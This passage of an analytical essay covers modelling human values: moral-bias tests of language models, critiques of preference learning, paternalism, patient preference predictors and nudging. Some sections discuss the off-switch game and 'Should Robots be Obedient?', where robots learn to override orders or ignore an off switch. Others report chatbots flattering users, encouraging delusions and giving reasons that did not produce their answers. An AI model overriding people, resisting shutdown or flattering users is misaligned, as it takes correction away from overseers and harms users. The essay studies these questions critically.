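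One such test changes the wording of a question but not its moral content. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no", a bias people did not show. These models could therefore advise against an action when asked whether to do it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. A model that reverses its advice in this way may be right in one version, but the moral reasons cannot explain its answer, because they are the same in both.

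Another test compares the reasoning a model writes before its answer with the explanation it gives afterwards. Samway and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 600 dilemmas about whom to save in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*. Models tended to appeal to duties before answering and more to good consequences afterwards. At least one of the two accounts must be incomplete, so neither is reliable evidence of what produced the verdict. Psychologists like Haidt have argued that people also invent reasons after the fact, so many humans would fail a strict version of this test.

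Researchers can also grade a model's reasoning directly. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts thought good reasoning should meet, such as identifying a particular consideration or weighing a trade-off. Larger models did not reliably score higher, and results on mathematics and coding tests did not predict the scores. The scores measure whether the right considerations appear in the text, but a model could mention all of them and still base its verdict on something else.

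All three sets of results come from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a model can get better at giving answers people approve of while getting worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that training a language model to be a useful assistant consistently makes it match human behaviour less well. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) likewise finds that training on human preferences does not by itself make a model's behaviour more human-like. Training on people's actual responses did make it more human-like in all four of the paper's evaluations. An assistant whose moral advice people admire may therefore predict poorly what those people would do.

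### Could prediction be all there is?

A deflationary view holds that understanding is just accurate prediction over a wide enough range of cases, and there is much to support it. Teachers judge whether pupils understand fractions by their answers to new problems. Many criticisms of Centaur also concern range, because a model that relies on a shortcut will fail in cases where the shortcut doesn't work. If a system never failed in any case anyone could devise, it may seem pointless to insist that it lacked understanding.

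In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that makes it harder to accept that accurate prediction is the same as understanding. The machine stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the one it needs. It would pass any test within that length, yet it seems to understand nothing. A deflationist can answer that nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many conversations to store. Any real system with the same range would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and perhaps that is understanding. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the original view, because it makes how a system reaches its answers part of what understanding is and treats accurate prediction as evidence of understanding.

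The deflationist view faces a further problem with wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a perfect forecast of Ben's behaviour would not settle whether he likes tuna. Their result still applies if the deflationist adds more behaviour to the range, such as Ben's complaints when someone hides the tuna, because complaints are evidence of what he wants only if the machine assumes that people usually complain about things they dislike.

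A whole society can be mistaken about a moral question, so people's actual judgements may be the wrong thing to predict. A deflationist could instead require a model to predict what people would judge if they knew all the facts and had thought carefully. That is closer to what moral understanding seems to require, but researchers have almost no examples of such judgements to train or score a model on, and they would have to decide for themselves what counts as careful thought.

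## What do preferences leave out, and can richer models supply it?

If a person's choices are a poor guide to what she values, a system that acts on a model of those choices can go wrong even when the model predicts them correctly. Most methods for aligning AI systems run this risk because they learn from preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's comparisons of answers, and the systems that rank posts on social media use clicks and viewing time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and argue that designers should not make preferences the target, because they are only evidence of what people care about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from AI systems to markets and governments. The papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

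### What a ranking cannot record

A woman who works every weekend ranks her career above her friends. Edelman and colleagues point out that this ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Similarly, a record of what someone watches late at night doesn't separate what they enjoy from what they can't stop watching. More information is lost as it passes between organisations. A user's wish for close relationships becomes "engagement" in the ranking system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally revenue for its investors.

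A ranking also omits reasons. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way because abuse damages people's dignity. The groups could argue about this and perhaps change each other's minds, but a system that stores only the two rankings treats the disagreement as a difference in taste. It also cannot distinguish a society that came to reject slavery on principle from one whose tastes merely changed.

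Some options are also hard to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose a woman cannot say which is better. A utility function must give each option a number, so it might give both a 5. If the second country then adds a small relocation grant, she prefers moving with the grant to moving without it, so moving with it must score more than 5, and therefore more than staying. If she still can't decide between staying and moving with the grant, no set of numbers describes her preferences.

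One alternative is to give each option a range. If staying is worth between 4 and 9 and moving is worth between 5 and 8, the ranges overlap, and an assistant would leave the decision to her. But a model with ranges still models preferences, so this argument counts only against single numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and model a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against one another as far as she is willing to, and then decides. The separate judgements stay in the model, so it can represent what she gave up.

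### Sen's objection to revealed preference

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known criticism of revealed preference in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists used one ranking to describe a person's choices, her interests and her view of what ought to happen. If whatever she chooses counts as what she prefers, and whatever she prefers counts as good for her, then by definition she cannot choose against her own interests.

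Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. When a woman gives money to a campaign against torture, her bank records the same payment whichever motive she has. If the thought of torture makes her ill, she acts from sympathy, and the campaign's success will make her feel better. If the thought doesn't make her feel worse off but she gives because she believes torture is wrong, she acts from commitment, and the gift may leave her worse off.

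In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen considered a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken an apple if there had been two. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. An economist could remove the inconsistency by treating "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking one of two apples". But the economist would have to know something about manners to see that this difference matters, and a list of her choices does not include that.

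### What people click on and what they endorse

Evidence from social media suggests that the gap between choices and values affects ordinary users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all these tweets in random order and rated each one, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

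The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards those opponents | −0.17 |
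| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site when their feed is ranked than when it isn't. But users rate the ranked feed only slightly better overall, and worse for political posts. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what users endorse on most subjects but a poor one for political posts.

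Milli and colleagues then took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and kept the ten that user rated highest. These were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter chose, mostly because the ranking dropped tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users may sincerely want such a feed, but someone who also values fairness to opponents might not approve of it. Asking people to rate items one at a time can miss their values too, although polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce in a set of only 20.

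The study captured users at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. In a smaller and more recent study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When asked to put together a feed for an imaginary person, participants chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. People may also be more high-minded when they choose for someone else.

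*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests ranking posts directly by values. A language model labels the basic values, such as tradition, that each tweet expresses, and the system reorders users' own feeds according to the weight they give those values. The paper reports that the method works, but the test was whether users could tell these feeds from Twitter's usual one, not whether they were better off with them.

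Joel Lehman, who later worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, proposed a more ambitious goal in *Machine Love* (2023). He argued that machine learning often serves what people want in the moment because that is easy to measure. Drawing on psychotherapy and positive psychology, he suggested that systems should instead support people unconditionally in pursuing their own growth. His proof-of-concept experiments were intended to show that language models could begin to act on such principles. Much depends on who defines "growth". If users define it, a system may overlook needs they don't know about, and if designers define it, they may replace the users' idea of a good life with their own.

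### Recording what people attend to

Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick models of value", structured representations that record why something matters to a person or group as well as how it ranks. They do not think written principles are enough. For example, if a student asks an assistant told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether helping her means giving her the answers, refusing or explaining the subject.

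Klingefjord and colleagues have built the most fully developed example. They record a value as a list of things a person pays attention to when choosing, and keep only those she considers part of living well. A person who values honesty might attend to doubts about her own claims, or to phrases a listener could misunderstand. They count these as two different values, although a survey would probably record both as "honesty". Each list goes on a "values card" with a title and a short summary.

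The cards then form a "moral graph", which records which values people consider wiser in which situations. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol in 2021.
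2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. If she offered a slogan, it asked what good the slogan protected, or when she had lived by it herself.
3. GPT-4 wrote a values card, which she could edit.
4. She read three stories, also by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser.
5. If most of those who judged a move agreed that it was a gain in wisdom, the researchers added an arrow to the graph from the first value to the second.
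6. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method that Google developed for web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly.

In the last step, votes build on one another. If people judge listening wiser than lecturing, and helping someone find a mentor wiser than listening, the mentor card gets some credit from both judgements.

Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but fell slightly in a simple vote count. They see this as a sign that the method finds expertise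 without anyone naming the experts. The evidence is slight, because only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%) produced that value.

Two other results can be read less favourably. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. When the researchers asked which cards suited a question, participants picked cards written for other questions about as often as those written for that one (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). This could mean that the values carry over to new situations, as the researchers say, or that the cards are vague enough to fit almost any question.

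### Roles and agreements

A good teacher marks her friend's essay by the same standard as everyone else's, whatever she would prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow similar standards, set by their roles. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. An assistant should admit when it is unsure what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. They argue that developers already do something similar without describing it that way. The workers who compare chatbot answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, and that may not be the one they personally prefer.

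Somebody still has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to contractualism for this. Contractualist theories, such as that of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that rules are justified if the people they affect could agree to them, or at least could not reasonably reject them. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories. Adding up preferences favours the chatbot, but the writers could reasonably object, so a contractualist might give them a veto.

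Since a system can't hold a negotiation before every decision, it would have to simulate one. It could work out what the parties would accept if they bargained, or what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Both methods rely on accurate predictions about people, and someone has to decide which objections are reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may not reach agreement, and suggest that they could then use separate systems where this would not harm others.

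The parent's question about homework shows what each approach would add. The entries here are invented:

| Representation | What it might store |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Take away the computer > agree on set hours > do nothing |
| Values card | The parent looks for signs that her son is afraid of failing, and for chances to let him take responsibility |
| Moral graph | When a child is anxious, most people consider it wiser to find out why than to insist on obedience |
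| Role-based norm | An assistant may advise the parent, but should not secretly read the boy's messages |
| Contractualist model | The parent, son and teacher could all accept "homework before games", and the son's objection to a total ban |

If the boy turns out to be teaching himself to program, the ranking still puts taking away the computer first, unless someone asks the parent again. The card gives an assistant a reason to reconsider, because programming may be a way for him to take responsibility. But the card contains only what the parent attends to, so it would not help if the boy needed glasses and nobody had noticed.

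### Who decides what counts as a value?

Klingefjord and colleagues class "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule and look for a value behind it, which in their example is helping the girl find people with more wisdom and experience. A devout participant could answer that she obeys scripture because it is the word of God, and that talking to an experienced aunt is no substitute. The method would then have removed the disagreement by rewriting her position. Participants whose first messages sounded ideological were no less likely than others to say that the process expressed what they cared about. This is some evidence that the method doesn't rewrite people's positions, but they said so after a chatbot had helped them put their views into words.

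Edelman and colleagues reply that they constrain only the form of values. They compare thick models to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. The comparison works for a rule such as "say what you attend to", but less well for the rule that a value must not be merely a means to something else, or for judgements about which value is wiser. People with different moral outlooks may disagree about the last two.

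There is also little evidence yet that thick models lead to better decisions. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. Klingefjord and colleagues tested how people felt about the graph, but not a chatbot trained on it. They also don't know whether their method would work in countries with very different cultures.

### Could better preferences do the same job?

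A defender of preferences can accept much of this criticism and still keep preferences as the target. Informed preferences exclude wishes that depend on false beliefs. Second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can deal with many addictions, since a smoker may wish she did not want to smoke. Sen himself suggested in *Rational Fools* that people rank whole sets of preferences and not just outcomes. De Font-Reaulx's formula also shows that a model built from desires and beliefs can record some reasons, such as Miriam wanting the vaccine because of the flu.

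Edelman and colleagues answer that these repairs rely on standards that preferences don't supply. A list of preferences doesn't specify how much information is enough, or which states of mind to ignore. Second-order preferences can also come from pressure. An employee whose manager has made her ashamed of wanting rest may wish she didn't want it.

They also doubt that anyone could collect enough preferences to recover people's reasons. In principle, a parent's choices across every possible situation would reveal what matters to her. But if 20 yes-or-no facts could affect her decision, there are about a million situations and 550 billion pairs of them to compare. A system would have to generalise from a small sample, which someone would have to choose. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know to ask about promises that are hard to keep.

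These are good arguments against the idea that preferences are neutral data, but they also apply to thick models. Klingefjord and colleagues had to decide what their chatbot should ask and what it should count as a mere means, just as an economist has to decide what counts as being informed. The practical advantage of a values card is that the person it describes can read it and object. She can't do that with a reward model, which combines thousands of comparisons into a score. But she may approve a card that is wrong about her, particularly if it describes someone she would like to be.

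## When does acting on a model of someone's needs become paternalism?

If a person reads her own values card and objects to it, an assistant that uses the card could follow her instructions, argue with her, or do what its model predicts is good for her even if she doesn't want it. Whether its response is paternalistic depends mostly on what she has agreed to and how free she remains, and much less on how accurate the model is.

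### Dworkin's definition

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. she has not consented to it, and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

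An act can be paternalistic even if the person affected doesn't object, because she may never find out about it. Whether it is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. An insurer that raises a smoker's premium to cover its own costs isn't acting paternalistically, however much the smoker dislikes it.

Dworkin considers the first condition the hardest to apply. Force, lies and withholding information that a person has a right to are clear cases. An assistant that tells the smoker about the risks does not interfere, while one that secretly deletes cigarettes from her shopping order meets all three conditions. Openly refusing to order them falls in between, because she can still walk to a shop. If the assistant handled everything she bought, though, its refusal would come close to a ban.

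Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is justified. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) writes that soft paternalists accept it only when the person's action is not substantially voluntary. Dworkin illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him, but a hard paternalist may sometimes stop him.

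A related distinction is between weak paternalists, who interfere only with the means people choose to their own ends, and strong paternalists, who also interfere with the ends. Weak paternalists would force someone to wear a seat belt if she cares more about safety than convenience. Strong paternalists would also force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in his hair. A model that separates a person's beliefs from her values could therefore help a weak paternalist, who needs to know which of the two is mistaken.

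### Why accuracy is not permission

None of Dworkin's conditions depends on whether the belief about the person's welfare is true. An agent with a perfect model could therefore still act paternalistically, although the model's accuracy might help to justify the interference.

Arneson describes two arguments against paternalism. The first is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run. More accurate models of people's needs weaken this argument, since fewer interventions would be mistakes. The second is that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy even when it turns out well, and a more accurate model does not affect this argument.

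The two arguments overlap if making one's own decisions is part of a good life. A model may predict that a smoker would live six years longer if someone took away her cigarettes, but it can't determine how bad it would be for her to lose control of her own habits, because that is partly a moral question. Dworkin says any sensible view has to distinguish good done at a person's request from good forced on her.

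A defender of paternalism could reply that if a model reliably identified when interference does more good than harm, leaving people alone in those cases would let them come to harm for the sake of a principle. Dworkin takes this argument seriously. He also describes a contractualist defence, which justifies interference if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. Many people might accept compulsory seat belts on these terms because they know they tend to neglect future benefits. This seems a better defence than accuracy alone, but a company could easily abuse it by claiming that its users "would agree" to almost anything.

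### When a machine has reason to ask

Computer scientists have studied the narrower question of whether a machine designed only to benefit someone has any reason to let her overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

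Suppose an assistant has inferred that a student's evenings with friends are holding back his research, much as the system built by Zhao and colleagues did for one participant. It can fill his Thursday evening with research time straight away, or ask him first. In this invented example, the change is worth 10 points to him if he wants it and −10 if he would rather see his friends. Let p be the probability, according to the assistant, that he wants it:

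value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

value of asking = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p

Asking is worth more because he says no whenever the change would be bad for him, and a refusal leaves him no worse off. If he gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the value of asking falls to 10p − 1, as the table also shows.

| p | Act without asking | Ask, and he always answers correctly | Ask, and he is wrong 10% of the time |
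|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the person always answers correctly, asking is never worse than acting, but its advantage shrinks from 4 points to 0.1 as the assistant grows more confident, and disappears when the assistant is certain. If he answers correctly only 90% of the time, the assistant does better by ignoring him once p, its confidence in its guess, rises above 0.9. An interruption that lost him 1 point would have the same effect.

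Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. They accept that a confident machine may sometimes overrule an unreliable person, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. In their model of human error, people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, whereas the student errs at a fixed rate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) updates the analysis and concludes that when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

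These calculations depend on the machine's confidence, which may not be justified. An assistant that wrongly puts p at 0.99 has as much reason to skip the question as one for which 0.99 is correct. The 2025 paper therefore warns against building AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

The calculation also leaves out the student's right to decide. A designer could include it by subtracting 2 points whenever the assistant acts without asking. At p = 1, with the same 10% error rate, asking would then score 9 and acting 8, so the assistant would ask even when it was certain. But if the stakes were ten times higher and the penalty stayed the same, acting would again score higher. Someone who believes in a right to autonomy would say that the right should not depend on the stakes in this way.

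### When the model leaves something out

The off-switch game leaves out how a machine becomes confident. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn what a person wants from her orders. At every step she gives an order, and the robot either follows it or takes the action that best fits its current estimate of what she wants.

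They prove that if she sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, the best robot of this kind gives her better results on average than one that always obeys. To do this, it must sometimes disobey. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience. But the robot also takes longer to learn, because her orders are noisier evidence.

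These results change when the model is wrong about what she cares about. The researchers simulated robots that scored actions on too few features or too many. Robots with irrelevant extra features were too obedient but still did better than if they had followed every order. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

If the student's assistant has a model that covers research, sleep and money but not friendship, his refusals to give up Thursdays look like mistakes, and the assistant may become more willing to ignore them. Models of real people probably leave out a lot, as digital twins do.

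Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The robot obeys for the first few rounds and checks how often it would have followed the first order if it had acted on its model, given only that order. A robot with the right features should nearly always do so, at least with the estimation method they recommend. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with ten such rounds, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

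These were simple simulations, in which each choice was independent of the last and people's wants were weighted sums of features. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Speaking for patients who cannot

When an adult is too ill or injured to make a medical decision, a relative or other surrogate usually makes it for them. In many countries, the surrogate must choose what the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to make the same decision. Most people leave no written instructions, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, so surrogates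 often have to guess.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to help with the factual question of what a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would use large surveys to estimate a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, not those of people who share her characteristics. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4, which would be a language model fine-tuned on material the patient had produced herself, such as social media posts.

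Human surrogates do not set a very high standard for predicting what patients want. Researchers usually test them by asking patients what they would want in an imagined emergency and asking surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review that put surrogates' accuracy at 68%. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than legally assigned relatives, and discussing treatment beforehand did not significantly improve accuracy.

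Even these percentages can make surrogates seem better at predicting patients' wishes than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time. In one scenario, they were right in 96% of cases about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always said yes would have done slightly better. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.18 in that scenario and −0.02 in the worst one. This may help explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance despite the figure of 68%. A predictor that beat 68% could likewise owe its success to choosing popular answers, as digital twins often do.

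Researchers have only begun to test predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first machine-learning proof of concept, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on health and ageing. Because its predictor is population-based, the study doesn't show whether a P4 would work. The mixed results that Di Cursi and colleagues got from Facebook posts give some reason to doubt that it would. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict.

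*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, published in 2026, argues that if a patient has left good evidence of her wishes, her doctors and family can use it without a P4, and if she hasn't, a P4 has nothing to learn from. A P4 may still help in some cases, because a model could find relevant remarks in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read at the bedside. Showing the family those remarks would then be more useful than only giving them a prediction.

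A more basic objection is that correctly predicting that someone would consent is not the same as getting their consent. If a man takes his neighbour's car while she is asleep, he does not have her permission, even if he is right that she would have lent it to him. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* says similarly that, in medicine, predicted preferences must not replace a patient's own account when she can give one. It also reports an Italian ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

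This objection is decisive when the patient is awake and able to decide. It is weaker when she is unconscious, because she can't consent to her daughter's guess either. She may have appointed her daughter in advance, but she could also have authorised a P4 and said how much weight to give it. Following the P4's prediction would not be paternalism on Dworkin's definition, because the reason for the treatment would be what she would have chosen, not what is good for her. Relatives may be more paternalistic than the model. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to her preferences.

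In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor of patients' preferences, but many thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny patients expensive care.

### The harm that obedience can do

Most people who use an AI assistant are conscious and can say what they want. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more worried that assistants will comply too readily. They point out that a good parent does not agree to every request for sweets, and a therapist does not accept every story a client tells. Training a language model on people's ratings of single answers, by contrast, rewards whatever pleases the user at the time.

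Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone who rarely replies to her messages is still interested in her. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be true the first time. But hearing it for weeks can keep her from accepting that the other person has probably lost interest. A rater who sees only one exchange would have no reason to mark the answer down. Anderson and colleagues also cite press reports of people who spiralled into delusions with a chatbot's encouragement. In one case, the user mentioned rising stress and asked for sanity checks, but the chatbot carried on as before.

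They summarise research that found that language models endorse questionable views of a situation far more often than people do, and that flattering models make users more dependent and less inclined to help others. In another study they cite, people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve. A chatbot can also defer too much to some users and not others. Williams and colleagues' chatbot encouraged harmful urges only in the few simulated users who rewarded it.

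None of this shows that assistants need to be paternalistic. An assistant can tell a user she is probably wrong and still leave her as free to decide as she was before. It interferes with her autonomy only if it lies to her, hides something she has a right to know or prevents her from acting on her decision.

### Training assistants for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Instead of asking only which answer people prefer, developers would follow up with willing users days or weeks later and ask about things such as regret or progress towards a goal. They could then train models to prefer whole conversations that turned out well. The proposal has three main safeguards:

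- Users choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks with them and a "coach" challenges them.
- When the assistant disagrees, it briefly explains why, in terms of the evidence or the user's own stated goals.
- Users can overrule it, change the goal or switch to another mode.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper warns that such systems could become paternalistic if they contain hidden assumptions about what is good, push users towards a narrow set of values and pass this off as kindness. It calls for users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues, and distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition", where somebody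 else sets or enforces those goals.

These safeguards deal with much of the problem. Someone who chooses a coach has asked to be challenged, so an assistant that challenges her has her consent. But her consent covers only what she understood when she gave it. Anderson and colleagues also want the assistant to watch for repeated requests for reassurance, disrupted sleep and growing dependence, and to respond with nudges, then challenges, then suggestions that she seek outside help. A user who signed up for help with her career might not expect the assistant to monitor her sleep.

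Explanations are useful only if they are honest. A system could learn to give whichever reasons best persuade people to comply, and earlier research on moral dilemmas showed that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. People may also rarely use their right to overrule the assistant, since they tend to stay with whatever they already have. Anderson and colleagues admit that making a mode optional does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they call for audits of these choices.

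Training an assistant to reduce regret raises a further concern, because it can do so either by helping people choose better or by persuading them afterwards that they chose well. As with Carroll and colleagues' "final reward", the system has already influenced the person whose judgement counts. Comparing users' later reports with those of similar people who did not use the mode, or with evidence that the assistant can't easily affect, might reveal some of this influence.

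Together, the safeguards are probably enough for an adult who knowingly asks for a coach, can easily dismiss it and can find out what its developers trained it to do. They are less convincing when the user is a child, is in a crisis or has to use the system to get something she needs.

### Nudges from an assistant

An assistant can steer people without refusing them anything. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing financial incentives. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, and so does an employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Sunstein and Thaler call this approach "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin replies that many nudges, such as warnings on cigarette packets, are not paternalistic in his sense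 because they do not interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy.

Hidden nudges are harder to defend. Dworkin describes an experiment in which office workers paid for their coffee more often when a picture of eyes hung above the pot. Most of those questioned had not noticed the picture or had not connected it with paying. He considers the view that a nudge limits people's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they knew about it. An assistant could apply this test by telling users how it is steering them. The nudge may still work, since a study of end-of-life care found that a default was just as effective when people knew why it had been chosen for them.

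In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that AI assistants could frame a large share of everyone's choices, which he fears would turn soft paternalism into "soft totalitarianism". Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that a layout nobody designed, like that of an old city that grew without planners, is different from one that a government or company designed to produce a particular result. He would prefer assistants to ask questions that help people examine their own reasons, as Socrates did.

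Koralus fears that assistants could steer people with nudges, but some of his own evidence suggests that nudges may be too weak to steer people very far. To show that nudges are not inevitable, he points out that strong framing effects are hard to find, and cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results). But those studies mostly tested one message on many people, whereas an assistant could learn what works on each user and try again every day.

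### Testing whether assistants override people

Researchers can test whether an assistant overrides people by changing only what a person says she values and checking whether the advice changes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this with medical advice from four models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each case appears in 13 versions. In one, the patient states no preferences, and in the others she takes one side or the other on six issues, such as quality against length of life. The models recommend a treatment, rate how aggressive it is from 1 to 5, and report whether they acknowledged her values and whether those values influenced the recommendation. Comparing the versions can show when a model repeats what a patient wants but still recommends the same treatment.

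The vaccine question in Twin-2K-500 suggests how many people a system might overrule while trying to help them. A well-meaning clinic that treated the digital twins' answers as consent would have vaccinated at least 41% of participants against their stated wishes.

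## What happens when institutions decide needs by model?

A government that controls shops, housing and jobs can act on its view of people's needs far more thoroughly than an AI assistant can. The Soviet Union and its allies did so for decades without machine learning, and their critics worked out many of the arguments that people now make about models of need. More recent evidence comes from welfare agencies, several of which have used formulas to set people's hours of care or to decide whose benefits to investigate.

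### Needs defined from above

In 1983 the Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus published *Dictatorship over Needs*, a study of Soviet-type societies. They wrote as Marxists but denied that these societies were socialist. According to Siegelbaum's (2017) summary in *Dear Comrade, You Ask What We Need*, they argued that a ruling group chose its own members, directly controlled production and distribution, and at first justified this control by the interests of the working class.

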